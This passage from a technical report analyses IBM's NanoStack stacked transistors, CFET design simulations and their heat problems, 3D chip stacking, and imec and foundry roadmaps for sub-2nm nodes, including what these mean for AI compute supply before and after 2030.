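5. It wires the p-type transistors from the side this exposes.

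Using two wafers lets IBM choose a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor. Silicon atoms form a regular lattice, and the direction of the cut determines how they are arranged at the surface. Electrons, which carry the current in n-type transistors, move best along the (001) surface. Holes, or missing electrons, carry the current in p-type transistors and move best along the (110) surface. Conventional chips use one orientation for both, usually the one that favours n-type transistors. NanoStack uses (001) for the n-type layer and (110) for the p-type layer.

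IBM builds the upper transistors in place, so it still had to solve the heat problem. In its tests, the heat treatment raised the threshold voltage of a conventional lower transistor from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased its gate leakage about a hundredfold. At a supply of 0.65 volts, which IBM used in one test, the higher threshold would leave only 0.1 volts to drive the current instead of 0.3. IBM changed the materials and construction of the lower gate, borrowing from a technique chipmakers used around 2012. The threshold then barely moved, and gate leakage was lower than before. In a separate paper at the 2026 VLSI Symposium, IBM reported lower transistors that remained stable above 900°C.

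IBM also staggers the transistors. When one sits directly above the other, wires from one side must go around one transistor to reach the other, so designers have to narrow the sheets to leave room. NanoStack offsets the two layers sideways so that wires can reach each transistor directly. IBM calculates that this fits up to 65% more effective gate width into a four-track cell than an aligned stack does, and a wider gate can carry more current.

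The bonding layer is less than 30nm thick and varies by no more than 1.5nm across a 300mm wafer. If capacitance rises linearly with thickness, a 30nm layer adds about 7.5% to a cell's capacitance. IBM keeps the exact recipe secret.

In IBM's measurements of NanoStack transistors, the current changes tenfold for every 68 to 70 millivolts of change in gate voltage. The minimum at room temperature is 60 millivolts, and TSMC's 2023 devices needed 73 to 75. With a threshold voltage of 350 millivolts, a transistor that needs 70 millivolts leaks about seven times as much as one that needs 60, and one that needs 75 leaks about fifteen times as much. The gates therefore still control the current well after stacking. This measurement gives little information about how much current the transistors carry when on, how long they last or how many of them work.

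### IBM's projected gains

IBM's headline figures for NanoStack are projections relative to its own 2nm technology, not to chips on sale. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *NanoStack Transistor Architecture for CMOS 7A Node and Beyond*, project that logic will take up about half the area and either run about 50% faster at the same power or use about 70% less power at the same speed. IBM also projects a 40% reduction for SRAM.

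More Than Moore gives gate pitch times cell height as 6,045 square nanometres for IBM's 2nm cell, 3,953 for an aligned sequential CFET and 2,958 for IBM's NanoStack. Aligned stacking would save 35% of the 2nm cell's area, and NanoStack 51%. Some of the saving comes from putting the wires closer together, which makes the cell shorter, rather than from the transistors. The height would fall from about 130nm to between 64 and 72nm. Going from six tracks to four would reduce it by a third, and the rest of the reduction depends on wires with a pitch of 16 to 18nm.

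Such fine wires are also hard to print. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* quotes an IBM scientist who considers High-NA EUV, the newest and sharpest type of lithography machine, essential for making these chips reliably. More Than Moore points out that IBM built its test devices without one, by printing fine patterns in several passes. Both can be true, since a slow, error-prone process can be acceptable for a few test devices but not for a factory.

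The power figure is harder to assess. In its press release, IBM promises "70 percent greater energy efficiency", which would mean only 41% less power for the same work, but the paper projects a 70% cut in power. More Than Moore notes that IBM did not explain how it calculated its performance graph, and that the graph covers transistors, not cells or whole chips.

A rough check with the switching-energy formula, CV², suggests that the larger figure depends heavily on lowering the voltage. Halving a circuit's area shortens its wires by about 30%. If capacitance fell by the same proportion, the voltage would have to fall by about 35% to save 70% of the energy. Starting from 0.7 volts, that gives 0.46 volts, not far above the 0.35-volt threshold in IBM's heat tests. NanoStack's wider transistors could help it work at a low voltage, but a working inverter does not show that a large processor could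 run fast at such a voltage.

SRAM may gain more from stacking than it has from recent shrinks. Each SRAM cell has six transistors, and the gaps between its alternating n-type and p-type regions take up much of the cell. Futurum's *Look Past IBM's 0.7nm Label* explains that the cell's area has hardly changed for over a decade because these gaps have barely shrunk. Stacking replaces them with the thin bonding layer. According to More Than Moore, IBM's smallest design measures 0.011 square micrometres, 37% less than the 0.0175 of TSMC's N2 cell. Since AI chips hold a lot of data in SRAM, this projected gain could matter as much to them as the one for logic.

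### Why density estimates range from 380 to 670 million

IBM states that NanoStack fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM told More Than Moore that this means about 150 square millimetres, which gives 667 million transistors per square millimetre. The experiments IBM lists are the thin bond, the use of two kinds of channel and a working inverter. The 100 billion figure is therefore better read as a density than as the transistor count of a working processor, although TechInsights writes that IBM has demonstrated a chip with that many transistors.

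IBM's cell dimensions give almost the same density if every gate position holds one n-type and one p-type transistor. Two transistors in 2,958 square nanometres is 676 million per square millimetre. The same calculation for IBM's 2nm cell gives 331 million, and IBM's 2021 announcement implied 333 million. Real logic is less dense because cells need gaps between them and some gate positions don't form useful transistors.

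More Than Moore accounted for this with Mark Bohr's averaging formula. The result depends on the gate pitch (42 to 45nm for NanoStack, according to IBM), the cell height, and whether cells need one or two inactive gates between them.

| Basis of the estimate | IBM 2nm (million per mm²) | NanoStack (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Two transistors at every gate position | 331 | 676 |
| IBM's announcements | 333 | 667 |
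| Bohr's formula, smallest dimensions | 273 | 548 |
| Bohr's formula, largest dimensions | 219 | 455 |
| Largest dimensions, wider gaps between cells | – | 382 |

The figure of 455 million comes from adjusting More Than Moore's best case for the larger cell, and does not appear in More Than Moore itself. NanoStack is about twice as dense as IBM's 2nm technology whichever method is used for both, so the claim of a doubling is more reliable than any of the absolute numbers. The gain is between 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold over TSMC's N2, which reaches 236 million by the same formula.

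### Transistors made from two-dimensional materials

Engineers expect that at some point after the first CFETs, transistors will need channels thinner than silicon allows. The leading candidates are two-dimensional materials, which form sheets as little as three atoms thick and can leak less current than silicon when gates are very short.

At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, imec presented transistors of this kind made with EUV lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns in current chips, and with equipment for standard 300mm wafers. The distance from one contact to the next was as small as 50nm, close to the gate pitch of N2. Imec used molybdenum disulphide for the n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for the p-type, and placed the two types side by side on the same wafer rather than stacking them.

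A pitch of 50nm shows that factory tools can pattern the material finely enough, but imec transferred pieces from other dies or small wafers rather than growing both materials directly on the finished wafer. Wong and colleagues explain that growing high-quality films can require temperatures above 800°C, while transferring them often causes damage and is hard to scale up. Factories also lack a reliable way to dope the films, which means adding atoms to adjust how a transistor conducts. The usual method, firing in ions, can badly damage such a thin layer.

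The electrical results are further behind. The two-dimensional transistors that TSMC presented at IEDM 2025 still needed more than 100 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, compared with 68 to 70 for NanoStack. TSMC doubled or tripled the current, though, by making the gate insulator electrically equivalent to 1nm of silicon dioxide instead of 2nm. Imec's insulator is still equivalent to about 2nm. Logic needs both n-type and p-type transistors, but the p-type are generally weaker, partly because holes do not pass easily from the metal contacts into the material.

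### How long a demonstration takes to become a product

For comparison, IBM (2021) announced its earlier 2nm nanosheet chip on 6 May 2021. TSMC started mass production of its own 2nm generation roughly four and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2025, and Intel and Samsung brought out comparable chips at about the same time. Those companies had developed their own versions, but Rapidus, the Japanese company that licensed IBM's technology directly, plans to increase production through 2027, six years after the announcement.

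The gap is longer when counted from a transistor's first disclosure. According to TechInsights, IBM revealed its nanosheet transistor in 2014. Nanosheets took more than ten years to reach the 2nm generation, although Samsung used them in a 3nm cryptocurrency chip in 2022. Intel presented its version of the FinFET in 2002 and introduced it at the 22nm node in 2011. SemiWiki quotes an IBM Fellow as saying that high-volume production usually comes ten years after an IEDM paper.

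IBM's 2021 demonstration used the type of transistor the industry later adopted, but the density IBM announced was too optimistic. By Bohr's formula, the densest 2nm-class process in More Than Moore's list reaches 237 million transistors per square millimetre, which is 13% below the best case for IBM's 2021 technology and 29% below the announced density. If NanoStack fell short of its best case by the same 13%, it would reach about 475 million, still twice the density of TSMC's N2. One earlier case does not establish a typical shortfall, but it is a reason not to plan around 667 million.

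IBM thinks NanoStack could reach production in as little as five years, and told More Than Moore that it would take "5+ years", which means mid-2031 at the earliest. The schedule resembles the one for the 2nm generation, but NanoStack is starting from an earlier stage. By 2021 IBM had been working publicly on nanosheets for seven years and had made larger logic and memory test chips, whereas the first NanoStack paper came only about two years before NanoStack was announced.

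Much of the supporting technology is also missing. IBM Research lists a bonding material that conducts heat better, improved processing of the back and edges of wafers, equipment for inspecting buried structures, and design software that works in three dimensions. IBM has also not yet tested the lower transistors before bonding the next layer on top. Without that test, a factory would spend money building working transistors on top of defective ones.

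If the first monolithic CFETs reach the market ten years after TSMC's 2023 paper, they will arrive in 2033, the date that imec gave for CFETs in mid-2026. But in November 2026, 快科技 reported that imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, now expects commercial use only in 2036. No manufacturer has announced a production date. Samsung built the CFET with the smallest gate pitch, but it reportedly plans to use the forksheet for its 1nm node (van Gerven, 2026, *Samsung bets on forksheet architecture at 1nm*).

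All of these dates fall after 2030, so stacked transistors are very unlikely to add to the supply of AI compute before then. More Than Moore considers a smartphone processor or a small AI chiplet a more likely first product than a large AI processor. The first customer will have to accept high costs and an unproven process, and defects ruin a smaller share of chips when each chip is small.

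## Simulations of stacked circuits and of the heat they trap

No factory can yet make a processor from stacked transistors, so engineers estimate the benefits by simulation. They design a circuit for a manufacturing process that does not exist yet, vary the transistors or the cell layout, and compare the resulting area, speed and power. This method, called design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), helps them choose which version of a technology to develop before they buy equipment for it.

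### From one transistor to a test chip

Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues (2026), in *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies*, followed the whole sequence for a small AI accelerator, a 32-by-32 grid of multipliers. They designed it once with CFETs at the A7 node and once with nanosheets at A10, the node before it:

1. They fitted a computer model of one transistor to measurements of real nanosheets.
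2. Layout software drew 75 standard cells for each node, following assumed rules for gate pitch, cell height and wire spacing.
3. They converted each layout into a 3D model and calculated its parasitics, which are the unwanted resistance and capacitance of its contacts and wires.
4. They simulated every cell at several voltages and temperatures and recorded its delay and power.
5. Synthesis software translated the accelerator's design into a list of connected cells.
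6. Place-and-route software arranged the cells and drew the wires between them.
7. They recalculated speed and power with those wires included.

Many studies stop after step 4 and simulate a ring oscillator, which takes far less work but leaves out the long wires between cells.

### Imec's double-row cell

Many signals have to reach both the upper and the lower transistor, and each vertical connection takes up part of the cell. In *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, LaPedus (2024) warns that inefficient wiring at this level could cancel the benefit of stacking.

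At IEDM in 2024, imec presented a cell with two rows of stacked transistors (CFETs). Power runs along the outer edges, and a metal wall between the rows carries signals up and down for both. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec proposes double-row CFET for the A7 technology node* reports that one wall for every 3.7 transistors is enough to build logic and SRAM. Sharing the wall reduces the height of a row from 4 tracks to 3.5 and avoids the need to make an additional deep, narrow contact. An SRAM cell is 15% smaller than with single-row CFETs and more than 40% smaller than with A14 nanosheets.

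For logic at A7, LaPedus gives a gate pitch of 42nm and a cell height below 80nm. Their product is at most 3,360 square nanometres, 47% less than at N2. Imec's simulations of whole circuit blocks show a similar reduction in area from N2, 46% at the same performance.

However, N2 is three generations before A7, and nanosheet cells will shrink in between. The smallest nanosheet cell that LaPedus describes has the same 42nm gate pitch and is 90nm high. On those dimensions, 40 percentage points of the saving would come from shrinking nanosheet cells, before any transistors are stacked, and an 80nm-high CFET cell would be only 11% smaller than that nanosheet cell.

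The extra density also doesn't bring extra speed, because shorter cells have narrower sheets, which carry less current. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a 15-inverter ring oscillator and the changes needed to keep it as fast as at N2. A7 requires shrinking the gate and the metal facing it to reduce the gate's capacitance. A5 also needs the insulating wall of a forksheet, and A3 needs a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor, which raises the current by up to 20%. AI chips can still use the added transistors, but only if they can remove the heat.

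### Why two layers do not double the density

Stacking transistors in two layers would halve a cell's area only if they filled the cell completely. Contacts and wires also need room, so SemiAnalysis estimates that two layers increase density about 1.5-fold.

In *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic*, Jin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated stacks of four transistors and found that adding layers makes the problem worse. Their baseline was the flip FET, a two-layer design with one transistor on each face of the wafer and cells 50nm high. A four-layer cell is 60nm high but holds twice as many transistors, so each pair takes up only 30nm, which suggests a saving of 40%.

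| Stage of design | A7 CFET compared with A10 nanosheet | Four layers compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Cell dimensions alone | 25% smaller | 40% smaller |
| Average finished cell | 24% smaller, 6% slower | 13.5% smaller |
| Synthesised circuit | 25% smaller, 13% slower | – |
| Placed and routed block | 25% smaller, 30% faster at equal voltage | 12.8% smaller, 10.9% slower at equal power |

Most of the four-layer saving disappears inside the cell. The inner transistors need contacts up to 40 times as deep as they are wide, and the crowded wiring forces designers to make many cells wider. The basic building block is a column of four transistors, so a cell that needs an odd number of n-p pairs also leaves half a column unused. Jin and colleagues tried fitting neighbouring cells into these gaps. This saved 7.4% of the area of a small arithmetic circuit, but they expect to save only about 3%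 for the processor core they used as a test block.

Doubling the number of layers therefore raised the density of the core by 15%, but the extra contacts slowed it enough to cancel nearly all of that gain. When Jin and colleagues staggered the transistors sideways, as IBM does in NanoStack, the wires could reach them directly and a simulated ring oscillator ran 3.1% faster than the two-layer version. The staggered design requires more precise alignment, and they did not test it in a full block.

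Flash memory already has many layers, but its cells repeat in a regular pattern and share most of their wires. Each logic cell has its own wiring, and any transistor in it may need a connection. Even SRAM, the most regular memory on a processor, became slower to read and write in the four-layer simulation, although its area fell by 31%.

Savings in the cell can carry over fully to the block, as they did in the A7 design, or even grow. *Unveiling the Scaling Potential of Drain Merge through Active (DMtA) in CFETs* (2026) compares two ways of joining the upper and lower transistors in very short cells. The better one made the average cell 12% smaller and the routed core 26% smaller, partly because the design then needed 9.5% fewer cells. Crowded wiring can instead shrink the savings. *A Tale of Two Sides of Wafer* (2025) compares flip FETs with slightly taller CFETs. When signal wires were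 restricted to the front of the wafer, the flip FET's connection points were so dense that cells could fill only 76% of the block, and its area advantage fell to 15.4%.

### The assumptions behind the gains

The area result for A7 follows almost entirely from the cell dimensions that Benkhelifa and colleagues assumed. Their nanosheet cell has a gate pitch of 46nm and a height of 80nm (four tracks of 20nm), while their CFET cell has a gate pitch of 44nm and a height of 63nm (3.5 tracks of 18nm). Gate pitch times height is 24.7% smaller for the CFET cell, which is exactly the area saving in the finished chip. Only half of that saving comes from the shorter layout that stacking allows, which cuts the height from 4 tracks to 3.5. The rest comes from finer wires and closer gates.

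The choice of baseline matters even more. In September 2026 imec described A10 nanosheet cells as 5.5 tracks high instead of 4. With the same 20nm wire spacing, such a cell would be 110nm high, and the CFET cell would be 45% smaller than that. The benefit of stacking depends heavily on how far engineers can shrink nanosheet cells first, which nobody has settled yet.

The speed result is less certain than the area result. The A7 design was 13% slower before routing and 30% faster afterwards. Benkhelifa and colleagues attribute this reversal to wires that were 12% shorter in total, but that is a large effect for such a modest change. They also gave A7 insulation with about 20% lower permittivity around its lowest wires, which reduces capacitance. Yet each operation used about a third more energy than at A10 with the same voltage, and the 3.4% rise in the cells' internal power is far too small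 to explain the increase.

Both test blocks are also tiny. The A7 accelerator covers 0.013 square millimetres, so about 60,000 copies would fit on a full-sized AI die. A real AI processor also needs large memories and wires that cross the whole die, and these benefit less from shorter cells.

These comparisons all assume that the transistors work as designed. In imec's newest hardware, 85% of the lower transistors worked, up from 45% in its earlier process. In the journal *Nanomaterials*, Li simulated sub-1nm CFETs with small random differences in dimensions and materials. Their static power, which they use even when not switching, varied by about 82%. Static power is a small part of total power, but designers have to leave a margin for the worst transistors.

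Cost is also missing. Making a chip 25% smaller fits a third more copies on each wafer, so stacking makes each chip cheaper only if the cost per working wafer rises by less than a third. Going from two layers to four makes each chip cheaper only if that cost rises by less than 15%, although the factory would have to build another complete set of transistors. LaPedus thinks cost and technical problems may keep CFETs out of production altogether.

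Design software is another obstacle. Benkhelifa and colleagues wrote their own program to turn flat layouts into 3D models, and Jin and colleagues had to place and route wires on both sides of the wafer. Chip companies would need reliable commercial tools for this work before they could design a product with tens of billions of transistors.

### More heat per area and a longer way out

A chip's temperature depends on how much heat each square millimetre produces and how easily that heat can reach the cooler. Shrinking a circuit's area by a larger percentage than its power increases the heat per square millimetre. Imec projects that the double-row cell will take up about 40% less area and use 12% less power, which implies 47% more heat per square millimetre.

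Benkhelifa and colleagues found a larger rise in power density, from 70 to 162 watts per square centimetre, when both chips ran at 0.8 volts and the CFET version ran 30% faster. For comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, including power for its memory, and has roughly 16 square centimetres of processor silicon, which gives up to about 88 watts per square centimetre.

Designers can use the extra speed to lower the voltage instead. At about 0.7 GHz, Benkhelifa and colleagues compared a CFET chip at 0.56 volts with a nanosheet chip at 1.0 volt. The CFET chip used 68% less power and reached 62°C, compared with 125°C. But in their results, the nanosheet chip also ran at 0.68 GHz on only 0.8 volts, so the comparison is too favourable to CFETs. Compared with the nanosheet chip at 0.8 volts, the CFET chip would lower power per area from 70 to 55 watts per square centimetre.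 In their thermal model, each additional watt per square centimetre adds about 0.7°C, so the CFET chip would be only about 10°C cooler. At 0.8 volts, the CFET chip would be about 60°C hotter than the nanosheet chip.

Transistors get hotter than their surroundings, and this self-heating is strong in nanosheets and CFETs because materials that conduct heat poorly surround the channels. *Self-Heating and Parasitic Effects in Multi-Tier CFET Design* (Shahin, Benkhelifa and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of transistors that stayed on continuously. In a two-layer stack, the n-type transistor warmed by 62°C and the p-type by 74°C. In a four-layer stack, the upper pair warmed more, by 84°C and 99°C, partly because their heat had farther to travel to the silicon below and partly because they carried more current. With wiring added to form inverters, the hottest transistor warmed by 80°C in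 the two-layer design and 171°C in the four-layer one.

In a separate simulation, Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Thermal Network Model and Electro-Thermal Coupling Study*, found peak temperatures of 160°C in a nanosheet transistor and 261°C in a CFET, but the CFET had sheets about twice as wide and used 70% more power. Assuming the surroundings were at about 27°C, the temperature rise per microwatt was almost the same, at 2.4°C in the nanosheet transistor and 2.5°C in the CFET. Stacking did make the transistors heat each other more. This thermal crosstalk was 32% of each transistor's own heating in the CFET and 17% in the nanosheet design.

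Transistors in working logic carry large currents only while they switch, so these temperatures are closer to a worst case than to normal operation. When Miao and colleagues simulated switching inverters with a heavy load, the CFETs warmed by 68 to 75°C and the nanosheets by 74 to 81°C. The heat from two-layer stacking therefore seems manageable in single transistors, but removing the combined heat of billions of them is harder.

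Backside power delivery adds to the heat problem. To put power wires under the transistors, manufacturers remove most of the silicon there, which would otherwise spread heat sideways from hot spots. imec (2025) estimates that this could make a chip about 14°C hotter. CFETs will probably need contacts on the back of the wafer, so they would have the same disadvantage.

### Memory on top of a GPU

Stacking whole dies lengthens the path to the cooler much more. Putting HBM on top of the GPU instead of beside it would shorten the connections, raise bandwidth and make room for four GPUs in a package instead of one or two. But the GPU's heat would then have to pass through the memory to reach the cooler.

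At IEDM in December 2025, imec presented a thermal simulation of a GPU with four HBM stacks on top of it, each containing twelve memory dies. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the GPU reached 141.7°C under an AI training workload, too hot for both the processor and the memory. A conventional package, with the memory beside the GPU, reached 69.1°C with the same cooling.

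Imec's engineers then lowered the peak temperature to 70.8°C by merging memory stacks, improving the silicon that conducts heat through the package, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed, among other measures. Halving the clock speed lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, the target for the memory, but slowed training steps by 28%. The slowdown was smaller than the cut in clock speed because a GPU spends much of each step waiting for data.

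Imec expects the stacked package to outperform a conventional one despite this penalty. Four GPUs at roughly three quarters speed do as much work as three at full speed, while a conventional package has at most two. The result looks worse per die, because the slowdown offsets some or all of what each GPU gains from faster memory. The design is therefore most attractive when packages, space or connections between GPUs are scarce, and less attractive when processor wafers are scarce.

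The two temperatures are similar, but the 69.1°C package was cooled on one side only, while the 70.8°C result relied on cooling from both sides. Imec has not built the package, and its thermal study does not cover yield. A defect in any of the bonded dies could ruin several expensive parts.

### The 3D chip made at SkyWater

One 3D design has gone beyond simulation. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT worked with the American chipmaker SkyWater to build layers of memory and logic on a single wafer. The bottom layer contains ordinary silicon transistors. Above it are resistive memory, which stores data as changes in electrical resistance, and carbon nanotube transistors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), the factory added these upper layers at 415°C or less to protect the silicon below.

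The chip is better evidence for the value of close connections than for the value of small transistors, because SkyWater made it on 90nm and 130nm processes, which are many generations old. The researchers compared it with a flat design of the same area that used silicon transistors and the same kind of memory. The 3D version read data from memory four times as fast and completed four times as many operations in the same time, with no increase in delay.

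Simulations of chips that nobody has built show larger gains. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) reports that simulated taller stacks were up to 12 times as fast on AI workloads, including some based on Meta's LLaMA language model. The researchers also see a path to improving the energy-delay product, the energy a task needs multiplied by the time it takes, by 100 to 1,000 times. For example, a chip that was about 32 times as fast and used about a thirty-second of the energy per task would reach the upper figure.

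A fourfold gain over an old flat chip also doesn't imply the same gain over a modern GPU, which has large SRAM caches, fast HBM and far smaller transistors than the SkyWater process. To show a similar benefit there, the researchers would have to build nanotube transistors and memory above a leading-edge processor and keep all the layers cool. SkyWater's process does come with a design kit, so other engineers can now design layered chips and have them made in a commercial factory.

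## What the published roadmaps promise, and how earlier ones fared

Only research roadmaps give dates for the A7 and A5 nodes that engineers simulate. No foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others) has told customers when it will sell either one. Research roadmaps and foundry schedules are different kinds of evidence, with different track records.

### Who stands behind a date

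Imec works with chipmakers and toolmakers, who use its roadmap to plan the machines, materials and design software each node will need. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* notes that research for a node can begin a decade before chipmakers use the results. The IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems is similar. Neither imec nor the IEEE sells chips, so neither loses customers when a roadmap date is missed.

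A foundry's customers start designing products for a node years before it is ready, so a late node would delay all of those products. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that by May 2026 TSMC had received about 25 finished designs for its 2nm generation, and customers were working on more than 70 others.

Foundries also have to commit early. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Even at five years, a foundry that wanted to make a sub-1nm node in high volume by the end of 2029 had to start by the end of 2024.

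"Production" can refer to several stages. In risk production, a foundry makes early wafers for customers before it has fully proven the process. Volume production of A14 is due about a year after risk production, and large deliveries take longer still. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, but N2 brought in only 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

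### Imec's nodes from 2026 to 2041

Imec presented its current roadmap in May 2026. The last two columns of this table come from multiplying gate pitch by cell height.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Area (nm²) | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
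| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

The series ends with A2 in about 2041. The 3.2-fold gain from N2 to A3 takes twelve years, which is about 10% a year, or a doubling every seven years. Moore's Law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, means 41% a year. Even if A10 arrives at the early end of imec's range, the gain over N2 by the end of 2030 is only 1.5-fold.

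From N2 to A10, much of the density gain comes from finer wiring. Dividing cell height by the number of tracks gives a wire spacing of 22nm at N2 and about 18nm at A10, which alone makes cells 1.23 times as dense. Closer gates contribute a factor of 1.14, and removing half a track contributes 1.09. After A10, the spacing of wires and gates barely changes. Density rises another 2.1-fold by A3, and going from 5.5 tracks to 3 accounts for a factor of 1.8.

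CFETs make most of that second stage possible, but A7 may not need these stacked transistors, even though its name puts it below one nanometre. Julien Ryckaert, a vice president at imec, described A7 as the fourth generation of nanosheets and called CFETs a "contender" for it. Tom's Hardware points out that the gate pitch is the same at A10 and A7, so chipmakers could keep nanosheets for one more generation.

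Another imec chart, described by Mujtaba in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, puts the density of CFETs at 1.6 to 1.8 times that of nanosheets. The cell dimensions suggest this gain will arrive slowly. A7 is only 1.2 times as dense as A10, and A5 is 1.5 times as dense, so a gain of 1.6 or more would not come until A3.

Gate pitch times cell height is a measure of density that leaves out SRAM and the wiring space between cells. It also does not give the area of any particular cell, because cells vary in width.

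Imec's dimensions also describe a generic node, and manufacturers' own processes differ from it. Intel's 18A, which belongs to the 2nm generation, has a gate pitch of 50nm and a cell height of 160nm in its dense version, for an area of 8,000 square nanometres, 26% more than imec's figure for N2. TSMC's older N3 has a gate pitch of 45nm, which imec's roadmap doesn't reach until A14.

Imec and TSMC agree well on the density gain from N2 to A14, the only step for which a foundry has also given figures. Imec's dimensions imply that A14 will be 22% denser than N2, and TSMC promises a gain of close to 20% for whole chips. But TSMC needs about three years for that step, from late 2025 to 2028, whereas imec dates N2 to 2026. A density gain of 10% a year is therefore slightly optimistic for this decade.

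### CMOS 2.0

For the years after 2030, imec's roadmap also includes performance gains that cell area does not measure. In what imec calls CMOS 2.0, manufacturers would build a processor as a vertical stack of layers instead of a single die, making each layer on the process that suits it best. Dense logic would use the newest node, cache memory would use a node chosen for density and cost, and power management and external connections would use another. Always Be Curious describes labels on the roadmap such as "5.5T over 5.5T", which means one layer of 5.5-track logic bonded on top of another.

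Like other die stacking, placing logic over logic adds no transistors per wafer, but moving other circuits off the newest node can increase the compute from each leading-edge wafer. If cache and external connections took up 40% of a processor's area, moving all of them to layers made on an older node would let the same leading-edge wafer hold 1.67 times as much logic (1 ÷ 0.6). That would exceed the gain from N2 to A10, though the manufacturer would need extra older-node wafers and would lose some chips in bonding.

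Imec also wants to build more components into the interposer, the silicon base under the processor and its memory. It would add optical connections at A10, then cache memory and voltage regulators at A5. Memory density on the interposer would rise from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2. The cache's bandwidth per square millimetre would grow 200-fold between A14 and A2, from 0.01 to 2 terabytes per second.

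These targets depend on companies that now work separately. Foundries develop logic, memory makers develop DRAM and specialist suppliers develop cooling, so Tom's Hardware questions whether imec's plan to optimise everything together will work, and how well.

### What TSMC plans to sell by 2029

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so its schedule matters most for AI compute this decade. N2P, the baseline for two nodes in this table, is an improved version of N2.

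| Node | Volume production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Late 2026 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 8–10% higher | N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 2–3% higher | N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | Nearly 20% higher | N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | Some improvement | Some improvement | About 6% higher | A14 |

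TSMC (2026) announced in April that it plans to introduce two nodes based on A14 in 2029. A13 shrinks every length in A14 to 97%, which cuts area by 6% (0.97² = 0.94) and lets customers reuse their A14 designs. A12 adds backside power delivery to A14, but TSMC gave no figures for its gains.

A16 brings backside power to the 2nm generation. According to 李, in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, TSMC kept the gate density of N2P and changed the front of the chip as little as possible, so customers can move existing designs to A16. The extra density therefore comes from moving power wires off the front of the chip. TSMC connects its backside wires directly to each transistor's source and drain, which is harder to manufacture than Intel's method but saves more space.

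TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware analysis in which A16 and A12 are for data centres, while N2, A14 and A13 are mainly for phones and personal computers. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times expects AI accelerators to use A13 as well. If backside power adds as much density to A14 as it does to N2P, A12 will be about 1.3 times as dense as N2.

A14's figures imply a modest gain for an AI processor. A die of the same size would hold 1.2 times as many transistors as at N2. If each ran 10 to 15% faster, the die would do 1.32 to 1.38 times the work and draw 1.2 times the power. At the old speed, it would do 1.2 times the work with 10 to 16% less power, and so produce less heat per square millimetre. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, using 25 to 30% less power for the same work allows 1.33 to 1.43 times as much computing. These gains take about three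 years to arrive, and in that time yearly sales of AI compute would rise almost 16-fold if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

TSMC has good reason to be confident about A14. Wei said in July 2026 that close to 90% of the node's 256-megabit test memories worked. At six transistors per bit, each memory contains about 1.6 billion transistors. The largest circuit built so far from stacked transistors (CFETs) has about a thousand. A14, still two years from volume production, therefore has working circuits with more than a million times as many transistors.

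### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel plans to produce its 14A node in high volume in 2028, the same year as TSMC's A14, according to *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise* (Shilov, 2026). *Intel 14A* (Bada, 2026) reports that Intel has brought its schedule forward by a year, with a first launch in 2027. Eighteen months earlier, Intel was still trying to convince its staff that it wouldn't cancel the node.

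Samsung plans to mass-produce its 1.4nm node, SF1.4, in 2029 and an improved version in 2030 (Financial News, 2026). Until then it will refine its 2nm process. Its next full node would be the 1nm generation, with forksheet transistors. TrendForce's *Samsung Pushes Advanced Nodes, Reportedly Targets 1nm by 2030* (2026) gives 2030 as the target, but Sohail, in *Samsung To Reportedly Introduce Its 1nm Process By 2031*, gives 2030 as the target for finishing research and 2031 for introducing the process. The 2031 date is the relevant one for chip supply.

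Rapidus will still be increasing production of its first node, 2nm, in 2027. It would then have to develop or skip the 1.4nm and 1nm generations to reach 0.7nm.

None of the four companies has scheduled a sub-1nm node for 2029. The smallest by name is TSMC's A12, or 1.2nm. IBM estimates that its 0.7nm NanoStack will take at least five years from mid-2026, so it would arrive in mid-2031 at the earliest.

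### High-NA EUV

The foundries disagree most about when to adopt the next generation of lithography machines, known as high-NA. Numerical aperture (NA) measures the range of angles over which a lens gathers light, and a higher value allows finer patterns. Today's EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and can print details as small as 13nm. High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print 8nm details in one pass instead of several.

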